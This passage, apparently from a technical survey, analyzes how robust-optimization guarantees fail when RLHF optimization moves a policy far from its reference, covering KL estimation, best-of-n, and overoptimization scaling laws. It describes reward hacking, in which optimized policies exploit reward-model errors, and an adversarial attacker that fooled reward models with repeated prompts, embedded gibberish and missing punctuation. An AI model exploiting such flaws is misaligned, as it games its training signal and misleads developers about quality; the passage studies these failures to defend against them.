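Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator works only if its set of models includes the true one. Similarly, training against a ball of distributions gives a guarantee for the optimized policy only if the ball contains that policy's output distribution. A radius large enough to include it may also admit so many other distributions that the guaranteed loss is too high to be useful. With some divergences, no radius is large enough to include it.

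### Outputs outside the center's support

Let $Q$ be the center of the ball, and let $P$ give total probability $m$ to responses outside the support of $Q$. The sum that defines an f-divergence then has terms with $Q(y)=0$, where the ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ is undefined. The usual convention, which Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also adopt, gives each such term its limit as $Q(y)$ shrinks to zero:

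$$\lim_{q\to0}\,q\,f\!\left(\frac pq\right)=p\,f^\infty,\qquad f^\infty=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

The terms outside the support therefore add up to $m f^\infty$. Since $f$ is convex, Jensen's inequality puts the terms inside the support at $f(1-m)$ or more, so

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;f(1-m)+m f^\infty.$$

If $f(t)/t$ grows without limit, the right-hand side is infinite for every positive $m$, and no ball of finite radius contains $P$. If $f^\infty$ is finite, the inequality gives the most probability that a distribution in a ball of radius ρ can put outside $Q$'s support. A distribution reaches that maximum by keeping $Q$'s proportions inside the support.

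| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $f^\infty$ | Most probability outside the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t$ | infinite | 0 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | infinite | 0 |
| Total variation | $\lvert t-1\rvert/2$ | 1/2 | ρ |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ | $-\log t$ | 0 | $1-e^{-\rho}$ |

Gao and Kleywegt object that reverse KL, also called Burg entropy, lets the adversary move the same amount of probability to any set of outcomes, however extreme. Total variation has the same defect.

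In the four-response example, no KL or chi-squared ball around the reference policy contains a policy that ever gives Unseen. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 contains policies that give it 5% of the time, but the usual training algorithm excludes them because it only reweights responses already in the sample. It maximizes $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$ over weights $p_i$ on $n$ labeled responses, subject to $\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-1/n|\le\rho$. The solution moves weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest.

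Suppose the loss is the amount by which the reward model overrates a response, which is 0 for Plain and Good, 6 for Exploit and 16 for Unseen. A sample of 1,000 reference responses will probably contain no Exploit, and the worst case computed from it is then zero at every radius. The true worst case over the ball of radius 0.05 is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Finding that value would require searching all possible responses for the highest loss, and the loss is unknown for any response that nobody has judged.

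A language model gives every string some probability, so a ball around the reference policy doesn't rule out any string for lack of support. But the developer trains on a sample. Liu and colleagues note that an f-divergence ball around a finite sample contains either no continuous distribution or every distribution. Almost the same is true for long text. Two samples of 300-word responses will rarely have a response in common, so nearly all of the reference policy's probability lies outside any sample of 100,000 of its responses. A total variation ball around the sample therefore contains even the reference policy only if its radius is close to 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution.

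### The covering dilemma

Suppose the developer could center the ball on the reference policy $Q$ and compute its worst case exactly. The earlier formula for the distance to a subpopulation applies to any event $E$ with positive probability. If $Q_E$ is $Q$ conditioned on $E$, every probability inside $E$ grows by a factor of $1/Q(E)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_E\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y\in E}Q_E(y)\log\frac{1}{Q(E)}=\log\frac{1}{Q(E)}.$$

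A ball of radius ρ contains the reference distribution conditioned on any event of probability at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the average loss on the worst such event.

If the optimized policy ends up 30 nats from the reference, a ball that contains it is very large. For any event with probability at least $e^{-30}$ (about $10^{-13}$) under the reference, the ball includes a distribution that makes that event certain. One such event is a particular 43-token response whose tokens each have probability one half. Even an event of probability $10^{-26}$ can rise to a probability of one half within the ball. The worst-case loss over this ball is therefore close to the reward model's highest loss on almost any text the reference could conceivably write. Unless the reward model is accurate nearly everywhere, the guarantee gives almost no information about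 the policy the developer actually has.

The problem is worse for a ball around a sample. A distribution that puts all its probability on one of $N$ examples lies $\log N$ nats from the sample, and no distribution over the sample is farther away. With 33,000 examples, that distance is 10.4 nats, and training against any larger ball minimizes the highest loss on any single example. A 30-nat ball would exclude any distribution over the sample only if the sample had more than $10^{13}$ examples.

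The dilemma also appears at small distances. In the four-response example, the policy at β = 1/3 and the policy that gives Good 99.6% of the time are both 2.27 nats from the reference. A KL ball of that radius contains policies that give Exploit up to 31% of the time, so it guarantees only that the average overestimate is at most 1.9 points. The actual average overestimate is 1.3 points for the bad policy (β = 1/3) and zero for the good one.

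Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, raise the same problem in ordinary prediction. A set large enough to include the shift can be too conservative, and they cite experiments in which the lost performance offset the benefit of protection. They instead prepare only for distributions that lie in two Wasserstein balls at once. One ball surrounds an estimate from a parametric model, which extrapolates well if its formula is right, and the other surrounds an estimate from nearby data points, which needs no formula but becomes unreliable far from the data. Both estimates predict where the outcomes will fall, which an RLHF developer already knows.

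### Repairs that depend on a metric

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability moves, so a ball of finite radius can include distributions with new outputs. Wang and colleagues chose it for their robust version of repeated retraining partly for this reason. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, applies it to a state government that must decide who should join an employment program but has trial data only from another state. Earlier robust methods assumed that the target population had no outcomes outside the support of the trial population. Kido drops that assumption and allows outcomes to move a fixed distance. This is reasonable for earnings, since an unobserved income of $31,000 lies between $30,000 and $32,000. He still assumes that the target population has no personal characteristics outside the support of the trial population.

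For text, someone has to choose how to measure the distance between responses. Moving probability $w$ over a distance $d$ uses up $wd$ of the ball's radius, so if a ball contains a policy that always gives an exploit 10 units from the reference's responses, it also contains any policy that always gives some other response 10 units away. The ball's usefulness depends on what those other responses are. To limit a policy, a developer needs good new responses to be close and exploits to be far away. When the ball is used to train a reward model, exploits must be close enough to include, while text that no optimizer would produce should be far away. A metric that served both purposes would put good new responses nearest, exploits farther out and irrelevant text farthest.

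Training also needs a loss for each moved response, which depends on a true reward that nobody has judged. Adversarial training usually gives the moved response the label of the original, which is correct only if no move within the radius changes the quality. If an exploit lies within the radius, it gets the label of the good response it was moved from, and the reward model learns the error that the training was meant to remove.

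Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to Wasserstein distance, which spreads the moved probability out smoothly. *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) gives the worst case explicitly. When the radius constrains the adversary, the probability of each sampled point $x$ spreads over new points $z$ in proportion to

$$\nu(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(z)-\lambda\,c(x,z)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

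where $c$ is the cost of moving, λ the price of the radius, ε the strength of the smoothing and ν a reference measure. The user chooses ν. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) recommends one that is easy to sample from and covers the true distribution. According to *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), the worst case has the same support as ν and drifts toward ν as ε grows, whereas the Wasserstein worst case in its example stays on two points.

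So the support problem moves from the sample to ν. If ν put equal weight on every string, gibberish would dominate, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ strings of length 100. The reference language model is a more natural choice, and it makes the formula an exponential tilt of that model toward high loss, with a discount for distance. If the model gives Unseen a probability of one in a million, then, ignoring that discount, the worst case gives Unseen about 90% of the probability at ε = 1 and 0.3% at ε = 2. Whether training prepares for Unseen depends on a smoothing parameter that the developer would have to set without having seen that output.

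Liu and colleagues smooth the KL divergence instead, using it in the reverse direction, with the sample distribution as the first argument. They show that the unsmoothed version can fail badly when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In their counterexample, outcomes are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For every radius below log 2, the decision that minimizes worst-case expected loss over the KL ball has a true expected loss above that worst case, with probability one.

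The proof relies on the fact that $\sin n$, for whole $n$, comes arbitrarily close to every point between −1 and 1. In a simplified version, the decision is a frequency $n$ and the loss on outcome $\xi$ is $(1+\sin n\xi)/2$. For any finite sample, some frequency makes the loss nearly zero at every sampled point, while the average over all outcomes is one half. A reverse KL ball lets the adversary move at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ of the probability to the highest loss. When ρ is below log 2, that fraction is less than one half, so the worst-case loss in the ball can still be below the true average. A search over a rich enough set of decisions can thus find one that looks safe at every sampled point.

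The smoothed version first lets the sample move a small distance ε in a chosen metric and then applies the KL ball. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is then an upper bound for all decisions at once, with a failure probability that shrinks like $e^{-rN}$, where $r$ is the radius and $N$ the sample size. For one version, however, the guarantee is that the failure probability is at most $(8/\varepsilon)^{C}e^{-rN}$, where $C$ is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. Covering a unit cube in ten dimensions with ε = 0.1 takes at least four trillion balls, so at a radius of one nat the bound is informative only with more than about 18 trillion examples. The KL ball also allows up to $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to be on any output, while the rest has to stay near the sample according to the metric.

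In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a generic metric can understate or overstate how much a shift affects the loss. If the loss depends on two quantities and is 1,000 times as sensitive to the second, a shift of 0.01 in the second changes the loss by up to 10, though the distributions are only 0.01 apart in Wasserstein distance. Changing how the two quantities vary together, without changing either one's own distribution, can produce a large distance but leave every decision's expected loss the same.

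An ambiguity set can also be defined without a metric. One such set contains every distribution under which no feasible decision's expected loss exceeds its average on the data by more than ε, subject to a limit on the size of the outcomes. For a fixed source of data, the required ε shrinks at nearly $1/\sqrt N$, whatever the dimension of the outcomes. But in RLHF the developer does not know how much the reward model's loss will increase on the new policy. In the four-response example, the reward model's error rate on pairs rises from 0.1% under the reference policy to 95% at β = 0.25. If the loss is the error rate, which cannot exceed 1, the set contains this policy only if ε ≥ 0.949.

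### Where attacks find exploits

Attacks on reward models give some evidence about whether a suitable metric for text exists. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They attacked three of the top reward models on a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the target reward model preferred the attacking response and the judges preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the success rates according to human judges, who saw about 50 pairs for each method.

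| Target reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary over-optimization | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The synonym method replaces single words in an existing response, so it searches only nearby wordings and meanings. It usually failed, even though it tried 100 variants of each response and kept those that raised the score most. A Wasserstein ball based on word substitutions would probably miss most of what the trained attacker found. In a separate experiment with a smaller reward model, Bukharin and colleagues rewrote responses in other styles, such as Shakespearean English and biblical prose. These rewrites changed nearly every word but never fooled the reward model, so large changes in wording can be harmless, as in Fang and colleagues' example.

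The exploits also differed among the targets. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron to responses without punctuation. Deleting the punctuation from a 200-word answer takes perhaps 25 one-character edits, fewer than many harmless paraphrases need, so edit distance would put that exploit closer to the original than those paraphrases. A response that repeats the prompt is far from a good answer in edit distance but close in topic. Gibberish is far from a good answer in meaning, but if it fills only a small part of a long response, it may barely change an average over the whole text. Nobody has measured these distances for the attacks, but neither edit distance nor similarity of topic seems likely to put all three exploits between good responses and irrelevant text.

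This evidence has a serious selection effect because Bukharin and colleagues kept only responses on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly, which leaves out errors the models share. Ordinary over-optimization, which is closer to what a developer would run, often produced good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. An optimizer that isn't trying to expose flaws may therefore stay closer to the reference than the attacks suggest. The results also depend on the judge. On Llama-Nemotron, the trained attacker's success rate was 83% when people judged the responses and 24% when the language model Llama 405B did.

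Disagreement between reward models could serve as the distance. Its correlation with quality, as scored by a stronger reward model, was −0.70 on the attacker's responses but only −0.05 on ordinary responses. It could therefore mark some exploits as far away, but it does not rank ordinary responses by quality.

Bukharin and colleagues avoid the question of distance by using an optimizer to find the outputs. They add about 1,000 attacking responses to the training data as rejected examples, retrain the reward model and attack again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. A different attack procedure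 might still work, and the method needs a second reward model with different errors.

### A guarantee without coverage

The best reply to the dilemma is that a ball need not contain the true distribution. A developer mainly wants a certificate, meaning that the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss of the chosen decision. Coverage is sufficient for this but not necessary, because the certificate only bounds one average.

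Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, distinguishes two radii. The distributional radius is the smallest at which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, and the certificate radius is the smallest at which the certificate holds with that probability. The certificate holds whenever the ball contains the true distribution, so the certificate radius is never larger. The gap was large in Guo's 4,000 simulated portfolio problems. Balls around the sample had an average radius of 0.029 and never contained the true distribution, yet the certificate always held. Balls around a fitted distribution, with a radius calibrated for coverage, contained the true distribution 95% of the time, but their average radius was 0.138 and their decisions were no better.

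Guo measured coverage with a Sinkhorn approximation, which differed from the exact distance by about 25% on average in a small check. The certificates don't depend on that approximation. The more important limitation is that the distribution of asset returns in these problems doesn't depend on which portfolio the algorithm chooses.

With a fixed distribution, the certificate only has to cover sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Optimizing a policy changes the average itself, in the direction of the reward model's errors. If a sample of 1,000 reference responses contains no Exploit, the measured overestimate is zero on every response, so any reweighting of the sample gives a certificate of zero. The policy at β = 1/3 has an actual average overestimate of 1.3 points, so no radius would make the certificate valid. With 100,000 responses, about ten would be Exploits, and a KL ball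 of about 2.3 nats would give a valid certificate of roughly 1.9. But that ball is wide enough to contain the policy, so the developer is relying on coverage again.

Fang and colleagues identify another obstacle when the set depends on the decision. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for each fixed decision may fail for the one the optimizer picks using that same sample. Among 1,000 decisions, the guarantee would fail for about 50, and the optimizer favors decisions whose losses look too low. A uniform bound over all decisions fixes this, but its radius grows with the number of decision variables. By their formula, a policy with a billion parameters and 100,000 examples would need a radius of about 250 times the scale of the loss, ignoring constants. The parameter count probably overstates how flexible fine-tuning is, but the bound would still have to be far smaller to be useful.

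The finite-sample guarantee that Qu and colleagues obtain for decision-dependent distributions avoids this problem, but only by restoring coverage for every decision at once.

A developer can still certify a policy without a ball by fixing the policy first and then labeling a fresh sample of its responses. If none of $N$ independent responses is overrated, the developer can be 95% confident that overrated responses make up less than about $3/N$ of the policy's output. The developer can also use labeled responses from the reference policy by multiplying this limit by the largest factor by which any response's probability has grown. The table gives the number of labels needed to certify that the share under the new policy is below 1%, if none of the labeled responses is overrated.

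| Source of the labeled responses | Largest growth in any probability | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | not needed | 300 |
| Reference, quantilizer at $q=0.1$ | 10 | 3,000 |
| Reference, tilt at β = 1/3 | 2,179 | about 650,000 |
| Reference, conditioned on an event of probability $10^{-13}$ | $10^{13}$ | $3\times10^{15}$ |

The reply therefore holds for a shift that depends on the decision if the policy stays close to the reference in probability ratio, or if someone labels the new policy's responses. It doesn't justify a certificate based only on old labels after a large shift.

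### What would settle the question

A test of distance metrics would need exploits from ordinary policy optimization against many reward models, including exploits on which the models agree. Researchers would fix a distance in advance, check whether it puts good new responses closest, exploits next and irrelevant text farthest, and then repeat the check on reward models not used to choose the distance. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred only weakly to Skywork and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so a distance that separates one model's exploits may not separate another's. If one distance worked across models, the covering dilemma would be much less of a problem for text.

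Certificates allow a more direct test. A developer would choose a ball and a radius, train the reward model against it, optimize a policy, and collect human judgments of that policy's responses. Repeating this over many runs would show how often the reward model's actual loss stays below the certificate, and whether the certificate is low enough to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Guo's portfolio experiments follow this design, except that the decision does not affect the data. The test would have to cover the distances that policies reach in practice, since a certificate low enough to be useful at 2 nats may be almost useless at 30.

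## How far optimization moves outputs, as measured

Whether such certificates are useful depends on how far optimization moves a policy. The measured distance depends on the estimator as well as the policy, so two research groups can both plot "KL divergence" but compute quantities that differ several-fold.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. To get the log ratio

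$$L(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

a developer runs both models on the same text and subtracts. The KL divergence is the average of $L$ over the new policy's responses. Nobody can average over every possible text, so developers average over a sample.

The sample average is unbiased but noisy. If $L$ is normally distributed, as it is when an exponential tilt acts on a normally distributed reward, its variance is twice the KL divergence. With a true divergence of 0.01 nats and 100 responses, the estimate is then negative about a quarter of the time, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

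Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains a common remedy, which is to average $\tfrac12L^2$ instead. The reference probabilities sum to one, so the new policy's average of $e^{-L}$ is one. Expanding the exponential gives

$$1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\pi[L^2]-\dots=1,$$

and for small $L$ the average of $L$ is therefore close to the average of $\tfrac12L^2$. In the example with 0.01 nats, this cuts the noise to about a tenth.

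This estimator overstates the divergence, and the bias grows with distance. If the log ratio is normally distributed, a true divergence of $K$ is estimated as $K+K^2/2$, so 0.1 nats becomes 0.105, but 10 nats becomes 60. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) gives this estimator for the distance of its PPO policies. The bias mostly disappears if one applies the estimator to each token and adds up the results, because the log ratio of a single token is usually small. Readers comparing KL axes across papers need to check which version each paper used.

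Schulman's post also shows how to remove the bias by averaging $e^{-L}-1+L$, which is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) report in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that many RLHF libraries use this estimator and that its variance can be unbounded. The high variance comes from responses that the reference policy gives often and the new policy almost never gives. In the normal case with a KL divergence of 8 nats, $e^{-L}$ has a standard deviation of about 3,000, compared with 4 for $L$ itself. A sample of 1,000 responses usually misses the rare draws that bring the average of $e^{-L}$ up to one, so the estimate is typically too low by most of a nat.

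The formula also fails if the new policy drops some responses altogether. The quantilizer at $q=0.1$ makes every response it keeps ten times as likely, so $L$ is always 2.30, but $e^{-L}-1+L$ is 1.40.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. At each position in a sampled response, both networks already output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one can compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the token the policy picked. Adding these values over the positions gives an unbiased estimate with a variance no larger than that of the plain average. In tests on GPT-2, tuned to write positive movie reviews, the new estimates were the most stable of those compared. Models trained with the matching gradient estimator also more often reached the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

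Even an exact KL divergence is hard to interpret, because it adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. If the reference opens one response in 1,000 with a certain phrase and the new policy always does, that alone adds 6.9 nats, whether or not the phrase affects quality. A policy can also collapse completely while its KL divergence stays small. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a policy that always gives the least acceptable output, which the reference gives 2% of the time, is only 3.9 nats from the reference.

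### The value for best-of-n

For best-of-$n$ sampling there is a formula, so nobody has to estimate anything. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given response. Under the reference, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of a response at that rank. Hence

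$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ policy from the base policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats for $n=16$ and 5.91 nats for $n=1{,}000$. This calculation assumes that no two responses tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as an upper bound that is tight only under some assumptions. If a reward model gives every response the same score, best-of-$n$ does not move the policy for any $n$.

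The same density gives a chi-squared divergence of $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. The last column of the table shows the chi-squared divergence of an exponential tilt with the same KL divergence, for normally distributed scores.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Largest growth in any probability | Chi-squared, best-of-$n$ | Chi-squared, tilt with equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 7.3 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 499 | 136,000 |
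| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 490 million |

At a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, the two policies gain nearly the same proxy reward, 3.2 standard deviations for best-of-$n$ and 3.4 for the tilt. But the tilt's chi-squared divergence is more than 270 times as large, because the tilt puts no limit on how much more likely an extreme response can become.

### Ratios, visits and scores

The chi-squared divergence is much harder to estimate than the KL divergence, though it looks like the better measure because the harm from an overrated response grows with the probability ratio $w=e^{L}$. It equals the average of $w$ under the new policy, minus one, and a few extreme responses dominate that average. For a tilt at a KL of 8 nats with normal scores, half of the value comes from responses that the policy gives about three times in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 will nearly always miss them, making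 the estimate far too small, while the KL estimate from the same sample will be off by only about 0.13 nats.

If a developer reweights $N$ labeled reference responses to stand in for the new policy's, they are about as informative as $N/(1+\chi^2)$ labeled responses from the new policy, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. For the β = 1/3 policy in the four-response example, 10,000 old labels are equivalent to about 21 new ones.

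When an agent acts over many steps, the discriminator that ORPO uses to compare occupancy measures can miss rare visits to new states. If the episode has a definite end, the KL divergence between trajectories is an upper bound on the divergence between occupancy measures, because each visited state and action is part of a trajectory. Computing this bound doesn't require a discriminator. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio between the two policies, so the KL divergence is the average over trajectories of $L$ summed over the agent's own tokens.

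A simpler approach compares only the two distributions of proxy scores. If $S_\pi$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of the score $s$ under the two policies, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(S_\pi\|S_{\text{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

This separates movement toward higher scores from movement among responses that score the same. Best-of-$n$ and the exact exponential tilt cause no movement among responses with the same score, because both multiply a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can move a long way without changing its scores.

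Comparing score distributions has two weaknesses. If the new policy's scores are higher across the whole range, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions is just the rise in average proxy reward, which the developer already knows. The maximum mean discrepancy, used in work on iterated RLHF, can also detect differences in shape, but neither distance, computed on scores alone, can distinguish responses with the same score. If the developer in the four-response example clips the proxy at 1, Good and Exploit get the same score, so a policy that gives Good half the time has the same score distribution as one that gives Exploit half the time, as long as both otherwise give Plain.

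### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human labels would be too expensive for the many measurements needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

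With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$ (10 nats), where it still predicted the gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so they expect it to fail very close to that point.

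Both formulas imply a peak, whose location depends on $a$ and $b$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. If both peaked at 4 nats, best-of-$n$ would return to the reference policy's level at 16 nats and reinforcement learning at about 30.

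Larger reward models move the peak outward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ fixed across all proxy sizes, while $b$ shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Because the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, small reductions in $b$ can move it a long way. In an invented example, cutting $b$ by a third raises $a/b$ from 2 to 3 and moves the peak from 7 nats to 55. The same change in $a/b$ for best-of-$n$ would move the peak by a factor of 2.25.

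More data also helped, but the effect didn't follow as simple a formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 after one epoch and 0.684 after four, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. Policy size had little effect on the KL at which the gold score peaked, although a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion.

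Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-$n$, both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows like $\log n$. In PPO each update starts from the last one, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL without changing the gold or proxy score. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a higher gold score. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

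Gao and colleagues also found that an explicit KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. It acted like early stopping and left a larger gap between proxy and gold. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues support their claim with a measurement, but it comes from one setup, and they warn that it may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

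The weakest part of the design is the gold model. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48 and a wrong answer about potholes 0.55. The proxy had scored that wrong answer highest among 30,000 samples. The gold and proxy models are also built alike, so they may share errors that a person would notice. Newer gold models also differ from human judgment. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), built on Llama-3.1-8B, matched the human preference labels in its validation data 75.2% of the time.

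### Newer measurements of the peak

The reinforcement learning formula also describes direct alignment algorithms, which have no reward model and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that it rose and fell in the same way. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ formula, did about as well, so the data confirm that there is a peak but don't settle the shape of the curve.

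The peak is less certain to fall at the same KL every time. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests a training objective with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. On the Pythia open language models, KL grew roughly linearly for the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions, and neither collapsed immediately. The 2.8-billion version overoptimized severely at similar KL values. Ordinary KL-penalized training on the largest version stayed stable at a small KL. Gao and colleagues found the peak at nearly the same KL for two policy sizes, but they trained both with the same objective and against the same reward models. A radius taken from one training setup may therefore be wrong for another.

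The most recent work asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of true reward with standard deviation $s$. Two limits apply to any policy. One is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which caps the gain at $s\sqrt{2K}$ for a KL budget of $K$. The other comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy cannot beat the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. Together these give

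$$\text{gain}\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They also construct a dataset and a proxy that reach this limit up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. They advise letting the budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to it.

This rule determines how fast to raise the budget but not where to start. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 12.6 nats if every compared response is relevant to every prompt and 5.7 nats if one in 1,000 is, and developers have no direct way to measure $p$. The model also leaves out the fall in true reward. Its proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. Optimizing this proxy can stop raising true reward but cannot lower it. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that are worse than this best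 estimate.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the dependence on $M$. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached for $n$ up to 8,192, a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. For the 0.6-billion proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, so for the smallest proxy the experiment does not show which is the better fit. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better.

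These results give more information about the height of the peak than about its location. The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt and added data by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues simulated the exponential tilt by reweighting a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. A reweighted pool can be at most 9.0 nats from the original pool, so the experiment could not detect a peak farther out. They leave tests with trained policies and with human labels to later work.

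### Error weighted by the exponentiated reward

The damage from a shift depends on both how far the outputs move and the reward model's error on the new responses. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyze this in a simple setting, the Gaussian single-index model, in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. Each input $x$ represents a prompt and a response from the reference policy, and is a vector of independent normal variables. The true reward depends only on the position of $x$ along one hidden direction. A two-layer network must first find that direction and then learn how the reward varies along it.

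An optimized policy is an exponential tilt, so Higuchi and colleagues measure the reward model's error under the tilted distribution, which is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{u(x)/\beta}\,\big(y-\hat r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $u$ is the true reward and $y$ a noisy observation of it. Errors on inputs with high rewards count exponentially more than the rest. Since nobody knows $u$, a developer can use the observed label $y$ in the exponent, or the score of an earlier reward model that then stays fixed.

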